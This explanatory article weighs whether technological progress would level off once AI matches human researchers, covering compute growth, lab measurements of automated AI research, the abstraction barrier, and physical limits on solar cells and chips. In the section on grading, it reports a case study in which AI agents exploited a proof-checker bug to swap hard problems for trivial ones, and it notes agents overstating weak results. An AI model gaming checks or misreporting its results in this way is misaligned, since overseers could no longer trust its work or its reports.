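# Whether technological progress would level off once AI can do research as well as humans

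## What the question means and where AI research stands

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has human-level research capability if it can do every mental task in research as well as skilled human researchers can: reading the literature, picking a problem, designing the experiment, working out what the result means and deciding what to try next. No AI system can do this yet, though AI already does a growing share of research work, especially inside the companies that build it. Researchers disagree about how technological progress would change once AI reached this level. Some think progress would level off, either because AI would stay near the level of the people whose work it learned from, or because technology has few large discoveries left. Others think it would speed up, perhaps enormously. A third group expects something close to the usual pace, because running a clinical trial or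 building a chip factory takes about as long no matter how clever the planner is.

Doing research as well as humans is a narrower capability than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), for example, uses it for performance above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system could match good scientists at science and still be a poor negotiator. It also would not need to do physical work, so people or other machines would still have to run the laboratory.

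### Three things that could level off

A plateau is a long period in which a capability or technology stays at nearly the same level. In a slowdown, it keeps improving, but less quickly than before. If a field's performance used to double every year and now doubles every five years, progress has slowed badly, but performance will still increase about a thousandfold over fifty years.

"Progress will plateau" can mean that each new AI model is about as good a researcher as the last, at roughly the human level. One reason people give for expecting this is the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained on human work cannot form basic concepts that humans lack. The claim can also mean that AI research slows down, with better methods for building AI arriving less and less often. Or it can mean that technology as a whole levels off, which MacAskill and Moorhouse define to include scientific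 breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as well as machines.

A limit on the ability of single AI systems does not imply a limit on technology as a whole. If the best AI system ever built were only as good as one skilled scientist, anyone with enough computers could still run a million copies of it. A field that had a thousand human specialists would then get as much research labour in one year as those specialists could supply in a thousand. It would get less than a thousand years of results, because many copies would have the same ideas or be waiting for the same experiment to finish. But for technology to level off, all this extra labour would have to yield almost nothing, which would need a separate argument.

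The number of copies that could run depends on effective compute, which is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on it. If a new method lets a model do the same work with a third of the computation, the effect is the same as having three times as many chips. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), breaks the recent growth into three factors. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to tenfold a year. Ten more years of growth at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run ten billion copies of every AI system running today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

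That is an extrapolation, and nobody knows whether the trends will hold for ten years. But even if algorithms stopped improving, higher spending and cheaper chips would together still multiply the total by 3.75 a year, or about 550,000-fold over the decade. If spending also stopped growing, cheaper chips alone would make a fixed budget go about 58 times as far. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced systems may each need much more computation, which would offset the gains. That concern is much weaker if individual systems have stopped improving, because there would be no better, more demanding models to switch to.

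Technological progress could also stall even if individual AI systems went far past the human level. This could happen if little remained to invent, or if every remaining advance had to wait for experiments that more thinking could not speed up.

### Diminishing returns, S-curves and technological maturity

Most arguments for a plateau start from diminishing returns to research, meaning that each advance in a field tends to need more research effort than the last. Suppose every doubling of performance takes twice as much work as the one before. With a fixed staff, if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two, the third four and the fourth eight. If the staff also doubles each time, every doubling takes one year and progress is steady. If the staff grows faster than that, progress accelerates despite the diminishing returns. Whether progress slows therefore depends on both how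 fast the difficulty rises and how fast the effort grows, a relation that economists express in an equation for research output.

It is similarly uncertain how much capability additional computation produces. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI progress would be slow if each equal gain in capability required multiplying effective compute, whereas capability would grow exponentially if it were proportional to effective compute. They regard the question as open and allow for anything between these two cases.

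An S-curve is the path of a technology that improves slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears a limit. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate of a quantity $y$ with a ceiling $L$ is

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)$$

where $k$ is the rate at the start. A technology at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at nine-tenths of its original rate, so from the inside it looks almost exactly like an exponential with no ceiling at all. This matters for how much comfort to take from present trends. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has sketched a future in which AI progress stalls because the exponentials prove to be S-curves, or because energy and chips run short. According to The Decoder, it considers this unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. The missing flattening is evidence against a ceiling just overhead.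 It says very little about one ten times higher up.

The end of one S-curve does not mean the end of progress in a field. Computers kept improving after vacuum tubes reached their limits because engineers moved to transistors. Technology as a whole would level off only if new S-curves also stopped appearing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "technological maturity" for the condition of having nearly all the capabilities that could ever be developed. A civilisation at maturity would be on a plateau almost by definition, though that plateau could be slightly above present technology or unimaginably far above it. A plateau at the human research level would be much stranger, because progress would halt with most possible inventions still unmade.

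### Where the question comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that progress would not stop at the human level. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

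Most of the later debate has been about two gaps in Good's argument. First, he starts from a machine far above the human level, so he does not show that one merely at that level would start the process. The million copies are one candidate for the missing step, and Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives of AI systems as one of four routes to superintelligence. Second, he does not say how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long the design would take. If every generation brought half the improvement of the last, progress would level off at a limit. Growth could instead become hyperbolic if every generation arrived sooner than the last, meaning that the growth rate itself would rise as the quantity grew. In theory, such growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, in 1985, with first discussing that possibility for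 self-improving AI, and add that in finite systems friction normally bends the growth into an S-curve long before that point.

Bostrom's essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009) includes a plateau among four families of long-run scenarios. In extinction, humanity ends. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds without ever getting much further. In a plateau, civilisation levels off at or somewhat above its present state and stays within the familiar human condition for a very long time. In posthumanity, at least one very large change has occurred, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large share of people with minds well beyond the present human maximum. The definition of a plateau concerns technology and society as a whole, not the ability of any single machine. Bostrom also observed that the chance of having gone extinct at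 some point can only grow as the period considered gets longer, as can the chance of having become posthuman, so a very long plateau requires avoiding both.

### How much research AI does now

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies, in releases that *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes as patchy and voluntary. Almost all of it concerns AI research, which is software work that a computer can do from start to finish. Biology and materials science differ because their experiments are slower.

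OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can take on a clearly specified piece of research, even one that would keep an experienced researcher busy for several days, while people direct the work. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. (An agent is an AI system that works through a task over many steps by itself.) People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

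Anthropic's figures for August point the same way. The company grades its research and development on a six-step scale from the research group Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Claude also did the grading. *Inteligența artificială își face urmași. Cât contribuie AI la construcția noilor variante* (Vlădescu, 2026) reports that one agent picked out some 15,000 activities from internal messages and documents, another investigated how each was done, and a third rated the AI's part in it. The increase is probably too large to be an artefact of lenient grading, but the 26% figure itself is less reliable. It also counts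 activities without measuring how much each contributes to progress.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since looked at progress directly. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models have improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration, with wide uncertainty, to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains two serious caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow.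 Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In informal polls, staff at Anthropic estimated their productivity gain at around twelvefold. METR gave those answers very little weight. Even if those estimates were right, the company as a whole could gain only twofold, because the parts of research that AI does not speed up would take most of the time.

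Those parts show up most clearly when agents have to do a whole project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those in the original papers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the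 agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and had their own approach to the question in mind. Stronger models have also come out since July. But a test with a different design produced a similar result in October. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, unlike the grades in the case studies.

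AI research looks better when AI judges it. The Russian technology site iXBT describes, in *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an experiment in which nearly a thousand agents produced 936 studies in the twelve weeks to 12 November. Two AI judges compared 202 of them blind with recent human preprints. They rated the agents' work well ahead on experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and on whether the evidence supported the claims (9.32 against 7.23). The human preprints scored slightly higher on novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and on significance. The human graders in the case studies, however, had complained that the AI's conclusions did not follow from the evidence. They assessed different agents and topics, so the two sets of judgments don't necessarily conflict, but the difference is a reason to discount high marks that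 one AI gives another. The agents in the experiment also tended to choose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests, and people had set the general directions.

OpenAI's update of 18 November shows the same unevenness inside a company. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention, twice the share in March, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. The rise may be partly due to a change in which tasks researchers hand over. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the staff responsible for the first and largest stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited every central idea to a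 person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the update, some of them described ideas that had grown out of conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Staff working on later training and on safety monitoring still named only people. Some researchers complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking before anyone scales it up. One said they had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

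## The view that AI stops improving at the human level

Most of the ability of AI systems comes from people, who wrote the texts the systems learned from and judged whether their answers were good. On one view, this help would stop working once an AI system is as good as the people helping it. The system would then have no better examples to learn from, no new basic concepts to pick up and nobody competent to correct it. Handing research over to AI would also bring no further gain, because people would already have handed over all of it. Genewein and colleagues discuss the lack of examples, concepts and correction as possible bottlenecks, but do not predict that any of them will stop progress.

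### Running out of better examples

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, begins its training by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of mostly human text. The penalty for each prediction is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If $p$ is the distribution of human text and $q$ the model's, the average penalty is

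$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of human text, or how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor, and training cannot lower it. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from the human distribution, and it is zero when the two match. A model that did this task perfectly would therefore write as people do, errors included, and would score worse if it wrote better than they do.

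The argument for a ceiling needs two more premises. One is that models get their research ability mainly from this kind of imitation. The other is that the collection contains no research better than the best people have done, which is true by definition as long as people wrote all of it. If both are true, a model could match the best researcher in every field, which no human can do, but the data would not take it beyond that level in any of them.

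"Data wall" usually refers to a simpler problem, a shortage of text. Genewein and colleagues report that models are growing faster than the supply of new text that would improve them, and they cite an estimate that the supply may run out within this decade. Models can write any amount of new text, but there is some evidence that training each generation naively on the output of the last makes performance level off or get worse. A shortage of text could come before or after AI reaches the human level, so it does not explain why progress should stop there. A lack of superhuman examples would explain that, and more human text would not supply them.

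The argument's weak premise is that learning by imitation limits a model to human ability. Text is partly a record of the world, so predicting the results in a scientific paper can take more knowledge than the researchers had when they began the experiment. After the first stage of training, developers now also have models attempt tasks and reinforce whatever worked. Genewein and colleagues report that these later stages have begun to match or exceed the first in the amount of computation they use. This kind of practice doesn't require examples better than the model's own work, and programs that play chess against themselves have long been far better than any human. It does require a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

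### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of *From AGI to ASI*, hypothesizes that even a model with unlimited data might be unable to form a basic concept that no human has formed. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that a person forms the concept of red by seeing many red things, filtering out their differences and keeping what they have in common. This common core, which consists of experience, is the concept. People then attach an arbitrary symbol to it, such as a word or a pattern of voltages. A computer manipulates only the symbols, using rules that people designed to keep the symbols consistent with the concepts. Lerchner infers that computation always presupposes someone who already has experiences and concepts, so it cannot produce them. On his account, a clustering algorithm that groups red things together without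 help has found a dense region in its data but has no concept of red.

Lerchner concludes that running a program can never make a machine conscious. He does not claim that AI will be bad at research, and he expects AGI to be a very sophisticated tool that feels nothing. His argument implies a limit on research only if a system without concepts in his sense cannot do the work that new concepts do in science, which is doubtful. Lerchner compares a simulated mind to simulated photosynthesis, which makes no glucose. But a proof produced by a simulation is still a proof, and if a program finds a quantity that predicts experiments better than any known one, physicists can use it whether or not the program experiences anything.

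Genewein and colleagues also give a more practical version of the argument. They say current models are very good at absorbing and recombining concepts that people have already put into symbols, but have no mechanism for discovering a concept like force or causality from scratch. People found such concepts over millennia by observing the world, proposing models of it and testing them. The suggested remedy is for AI to form abstractions from raw sensor data and test them in the physical world. But Lerchner denies that cameras and robot arms would give a machine experience, because its controller would still be handling symbols. If that is right and new concepts require experience, as the philosophical argument holds, the remedy would fail. The practical version therefore needs its own evidence about what models can and cannot discover.

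The main support for this view so far is a thought experiment about a modern model trained on as much text as models are now, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on. They are probably right, but nobody alive in 1650 could have done it either. Those theories took many generations of work, each with better instruments and the concepts of the one before. The thought experiment therefore compares a single model without a laboratory to more than two centuries of physics.

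A fairer test would require only one step. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model that knew nothing later than 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) proposes a similar test with special relativity and the data available up to 1905. Relativity is an appealing case because the decisive idea does not seem to have come from the data. According to the summary in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026), Zahavy's paper *LLMs Can't Jump* argues that Newtonian physics faced no decisive empirical crisis when Einstein began, so he could not have reached the theory by compressing observations. Zahavy credits a thought experiment in which Einstein imagined what an observer in a falling elevator would experience. This drew on knowing what it is like to have a body, and a language model has only words. Einstein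 may well have got the idea this way, but that does not show it is the only way.

Models with an early cutoff now exist, though they are too weak to settle the matter. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They ask whether such a model could arrive at later inventions, such as Turing's 1936 theory of computation, but the test they ran was much easier. They gave a series of models trained on old text a few example Python programs and asked for new ones. Even with a hundred tries at each problem, these models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web, though they improved slowly with scale. Every correct answer was a simple one-line program or a small change to an example. In one case, the model was given a function that encodes text by shifting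 each letter five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

A model like this could fail to find relativity because of bad data. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, training on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Success would also be hard to trust, because their filter let through some later facts, such as the existence of the United Nations. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) proposes another kind of test, using artificial worlds with hidden laws, which would avoid both problems.

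Even a real barrier might only slow AI progress. Genewein and colleagues say that it could limit the growth of machine intelligence to the pace of empirical science, since new concepts have to be tested against the physical world. People would also keep forming new concepts at their current rate, and AI could learn them.

### Grading work better than one's own

An AI can improve by practice only if something separates its better attempts from its worse ones. In research, this is usually people's judgment or a test that people wrote. If nobody can grade work that is better than their own, the grades stop separating good work from bad once the AI overtakes its graders, and more training only makes it better at pleasing them. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Nobody yet knows how to measure general intelligence above the human level with frequent numerical feedback that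 keeps up with rapidly improving systems.

Taken literally, the premise is false. A mathematician can check a proof she could never have found, and doctors can run a trial to find out whether a drug extends patients' lives even if they know little about its chemistry. The premise is much more plausible for judgments such as whether a line of research deserves five years of work, because the outcome comes late and depends on many other things. Some of OpenAI's researchers complained that agents still lack this kind of taste.

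Graders would probably lose their ability to judge research plans gradually as the plans rose above their own level. Suppose they pick the better of two plans 75% of the time when both are below their level, and 51% of the time when both are above it. Enough independent judgments would still identify the better plan in the second case, but it would take roughly 800 times as many as in the first. Consistent errors are a worse problem, because averaging does not remove them and training then reinforces whatever the graders wrongly like.

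Automatic graders can go wrong in the same way. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof-checking program that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents quickly learned the trick and used it on problems nobody had solved. Several objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. This is a bad sign for other fields, because checking should be easier in mathematics than almost anywhere else.

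However, if the evaluation problem were enough to stop improvement, it would have stopped human science too. Humanity has never had graders better than its own best scientists, but science has advanced because experiments and machines that didn't work eventually exposed bad ideas. Human-level AI could learn from the same kinds of failures. Genewein and colleagues list scientific progress as one possible measure of superhuman ability, but note that such feedback is sparse and slow. This would make improvement slower than in chess, where every game ends with a clear result.

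### The one-time gain

An AI no better than the people it learned from would still speed up research if it did their work faster. According to the argument from a one-time gain, this speedup can happen only once, because machines take over tasks one after another until none are left to automate.

The arithmetic is simple. If machines take over a share $f$ of the work and do it $s$ times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

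$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With $s = 10$, research goes about 1.8 times as fast when machines do half of the work, 5.3 times as fast when they do nine-tenths, and 10 times as fast when they do all of it, after which the speed stays constant. The acceleration is steepest just before it stops, so an observer might well expect it to continue.

Rising difficulty would then cancel the gain in speed. Suppose, as before, that each doubling of a field's performance takes twice the work of the last, and that the next one would take people 16 years. With research ten times as fast, it takes 1.6 years, and the doublings after that take 3.2, 6.4, 12.8 and 25.6 years. By the fifth doubling, the field is improving more slowly than it was before AI did the research.

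All of this assumes that the amount of machine labour stays fixed once the handover is complete. That would be a reasonable approximation for human researchers, who take years to train, but artificial researchers are easier to multiply. Genewein and colleagues think that a field could have about twenty times as many of them within weeks by installing more hardware, or within hours by taking computers off other work. Anyone who expects only a one-time gain must therefore also argue that effective compute will stop growing, or that research gets harder too quickly for this growth to keep up. Only measurements of how fast research gets harder can settle the second claim.

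### Deutsch on universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues more generally that people are already universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. If so, an AI that matched people could not become a higher kind of thinker, which seems to complete the case that AI would stop improving at the human level.

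The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that some of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if brains lack only speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything that an AI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise.

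One commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that a truly universal computer has infinite memory and a brain does not, so limited memory may in practice restrict which theories a person can entertain. Another makes the more serious objection that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. With an endless notebook and enough time, a person could work out an enormous number by following rules without knowing what it meant. A person could likewise emulate a superhuman thinker by executing every step of its reasoning on paper, but any understanding might then belong to the person and the paper together. A defender of Deutsch replies that Deutsch never equated being a universal computer with being a universal explainer. That is fair, but it means that the theory of computation alone cannot show that people are universal explainers.

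Even if Deutsch is right that no mind could be to people as people are to insects, his claim does not limit how much people, or machines like them, can still find out. A machine that differed from a person only in thinking a thousand times as fast would do a millennium of thinking in a year. Deutsch thinks it is a mistake to worry about AI running on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. Faster thinking by both would hardly stop discovery, and Deutsch himself expects that explanatory knowledge can grow indefinitely.

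Deutsch's argument is also hard to reconcile with the others. He does not think that developers can produce a real thinker by training a program to meet a testable objective, because such a thinker would invent and revise its own objectives. If they produced one some other way, by his account it could form any concept that a person could, so there would be no abstraction barrier. If the barrier does exist, AI would level off slightly below the human level, because a few human researchers form new basic concepts and AI could not.

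### What the case would prove

If the case were sound, single AI systems would level off at about the ability of the best human researchers. Genewein and colleagues argue that large collectives of these systems could still go far beyond the human level, without any member having to be a genius. They cite a rough estimate by MacAskill and Moorhouse that the number of AI systems able to run at once could grow about 25-fold a year. The systems could divide up problems as companies and research institutes do, and an institute can already solve problems that no single polymath could. They could also organise themselves in ways that people cannot. For example, the head of a company staffed by AI systems could in effect talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

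How well this would work is unknown. Human groups benefit from having members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much copies of one model would gain from working together, and whether groups of them could do most research and development or only a narrow range of tasks. They also offer collectives as an answer to the abstraction barrier, but this is less convincing. If no single system can form a new basic concept, a million of them may only work through the existing concepts faster. Technology would still improve until the applications of those concepts ran out, but further progress would then depend on people coming up with new concepts.

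## The view that technology itself is near its limits

No researcher can send a message faster than light. If most technologies are already close to limits like this one, or have reached the point where the next improvement costs more than anyone will pay, progress will level off even if AI becomes much better at research than people, because little will be left to invent. Jason Willems (2025), in *Beyond the Plateau*, considers this outcome far more plausible than runaway progress.

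### Limits, costs and discoveries of little use

Willems argues that many technologies are now on the flat upper part of their S-curves, where each improvement is small. His examples are data-centre cooling, solar panels, the thrust of rocket engines and the number of transistors that fit on a chip. As the parts of a transistor shrink towards the size of a silicon atom, electrons begin to tunnel through barriers that should stop them. Correcting the resulting errors cancels part of the benefit of making the transistor smaller.

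Cost may stop progress before physics does. For decades, shrinking transistors made them cheaper, but Willems says the cost per transistor is now rising. Engineers could build a 100-kilometre successor to the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre particle accelerator near Geneva, but perhaps nobody will pay for it. He thinks a collider of 1,000 or 10,000 kilometres is almost certainly infeasible. Even the largest of these would be far too small to detect a graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity.

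Many of the discoveries still to come may also have little practical use. If someone proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, Willems expects that most technology would stay the same, because engineers have already built systems that assume it is true. Other hoped-for discoveries may be impossible. For example, nobody knows whether any material can superconduct at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Willems concludes that a plateau is inevitable, but thinks good augmented-reality glasses and treatments for many autoimmune diseases, though not space elevators, will probably arrive first.

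Rising costs are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. A calculation can get cheaper even as transistors get more expensive, if designers get more calculations out of each one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar still buys about 1.5 times as much computation every year. The next step can also be expensive without being the last. If each new collider cost ten times as much as the one before, an economy growing at 2% a year could still afford one about every 116 years while spending the same share of its income on each. That would be a severe slowdown, but it would become a plateau only if growth itself stopped, which is the conclusion the argument is meant to support.

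It is also hard to predict which discoveries will be useless. Number theory had almost no practical applications for most of its history, but much of online encryption now depends on it.

### Horgan on the end of pure science

The science writer John Horgan made an older and broader argument in his book *The End of Science* (1996) and summarised it in *Why I Think Science Is Ending* (1997). Scientists have found that all matter consists of a few kinds of particle governed by a few basic forces, and they know roughly how the universe expanded from the big bang and how life evolved. Horgan thinks this picture is essentially true, so it will still stand in a thousand years. Because people can discover evolution or quantum mechanics only once, he expects later researchers to fill in details and find applications, without any more great revolutions.

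Horgan names several other limits on science, including those of the human mind, which a better mind might escape. But he considers past success by far the greatest barrier, and AI would face it too. He thinks nobody can ever answer some of the deep questions that remain, such as what came before the big bang. Physicists would need an accelerator 1,000 light years around to directly probe the tiny strings that superstring theory proposes. Horgan calls speculation about such questions "ironic science" because, like literature, it can be interesting but does not converge on the truth. In a later Scientific American column, *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?*, he adds that literature is potentially infinite because it comes from imagination alone, whereas science faces physical limits.

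The most common reply is that physicists believed the same thing a century earlier, just before relativity and quantum mechanics. Horgan says they didn't, because they were still arguing about whether atoms exist. He also thinks it is a mistake to infer from a century of rapid progress that it will last forever. He is right about that, but it is at least as risky to infer that progress will end soon.

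The thirty years of science since Horgan's book provide a limited test of his view. Why Evolution Is True's *John Horgan makes a strawman argument against “consilience”* (2021) lists dark matter, dark energy and the Higgs boson among the things physicists have learned about in that time. Dark matter and the Higgs boson are weak counterexamples, because astronomers had evidence of dark matter long before 1996 and theorists had predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s. Dark energy is a stronger one. Astronomers inferred it in 1998 from the unexpected finding that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Horgan measures how fundamental a discovery is by how widely it applies in space and time, and dark energy ranks very high by that standard. Still, one such surprise in thirty years is consistent with falling returns in the field.

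Even if Horgan is right about pure science, technology could continue to improve for a very long time. In *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, an article for the American Physical Society, he said that his thesis was not about applied science. Applied science can be compared to chess, whose players have not run out of new games even though the rules are simple and well known. Horgan grants that this comparison has some force and that applied science has much further to go, but he thinks its limits are also becoming visible. His evidence is that decades of work had failed to produce cheap fusion power, a cure for cancer or any way to stop ageing.

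These examples show that some problems are very hard, but not that they are physically impossible to solve. Fusion powers the Sun, and some whales live for about two centuries. Horgan also wrote that overall cancer mortality had stayed flat for fifty years, but American cancer death rates have fallen substantially since then.

### How close solar cells are to their limit

Solar panels are one of Willems's best examples. An ordinary silicon cell cannot use all the energy in sunlight. Some of the light has too little energy to free an electron, so it passes through the silicon. The rest has more than enough, and the surplus turns into heat. These and other unavoidable losses limit a silicon cell's efficiency to 29.4%, according to research cited in *Highlights of mainstream solar cell efficiencies in 2025*.

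pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) reports that in June the standard tables of record cells listed 28.1% for a large silicon cell. That is 96% of silicon's limit, so a perfect silicon cell would produce less than 5% more electricity. The previous edition listed a silicon record of 27.9%, which ACAP's *What do Professor Martin Green’s latest Solar Cell Efficiency Tables #67 tell us?* described as edging closer to the practical limits. Another material, gallium arsenide, has reached 29.1%, according to a chart of records from NLR, a US national laboratory. The theoretical limit for any single-material cell in ordinary sunlight is about 33%.

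But people want solar power to be cheap and plentiful as well as efficient. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price per watt of solar panels has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. Better efficiency can explain only a small part of these gains, since even a cell that converted all sunlight into electricity would produce only about 3.6 times as much as the record silicon cell.

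Energy supply has a limit too, though it is much further away. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated on his blog Do the Math in 2011 that panels covering all the land on Earth at 20% efficiency would supply about 7,000 terawatts, or 600 times what people were using then. If energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century, it would reach that level in 275 years. Perfectly efficient panels would supply five times as much, but energy use would reach that level only 70 years later.

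### How close computer chips are to theirs

Willems's claim about transistors concerns how many fit on a chip. For AI, it matters more how much computation a chip can do with a given amount of energy, and there the limit is nowhere near. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least a certain amount of heat. At temperature $T$ the minimum energy is

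$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules, so one joule is enough to erase roughly $3 \times 10^{20}$ bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts the Landauer limit into arithmetic operations per joule. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one must erase about 8 bits, plus a few more for the steps in between. At 10 bits per operation, a chip at this limit could do about $3 \times 10^{19}$ operations per joule. Forethought's figure for chips in early 2025 was around $10^{13}$, which left room for about a three-million-fold improvement. If chips have since become ten times as efficient, which would be very fast, they could still improve 300,000-fold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle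 go beyond the limit.

Engineers may never get close to that limit, however. Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips of the present kind could become only about 200 times more efficient. Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, is more pessimistic in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, which stresses the physical reality of computation. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarises one of his main points, that chips have to move data between memory and processor. The Landauer calculation leaves out the energy this takes. Dan Fu of Together AI replies in the company's *Research POV* (2025) that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have, and that designing software and hardware together could yield another factor of ten. Together AI sells AI computing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the two claims are compatible, because better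 use of existing chips could bring a large gain even if the chips themselves hardly improved.

The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* goes further and predicts that AI will hit limits at about the human level of knowledge, give or take a factor of ten, because Moore's law is slowing down. Moore's law is the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Its slowdown is evidence that chips will improve less quickly, but it does not show that they will stop improving at any particular level. It would be quite a coincidence if the physics of silicon limited AI to exactly the human level of knowledge.

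Hardware is also only part of effective compute. Forethought estimates how much each source of growth could still contribute if nothing but physics stood in the way:

| Source of growth | Room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Software | about $10^{12}$-fold |
| Chip technology | about 200-fold for present kinds of chip, about $10^6$-fold near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production | about $10^5$-fold with solar energy on Earth, about $10^{14}$-fold with all the Sun's output |

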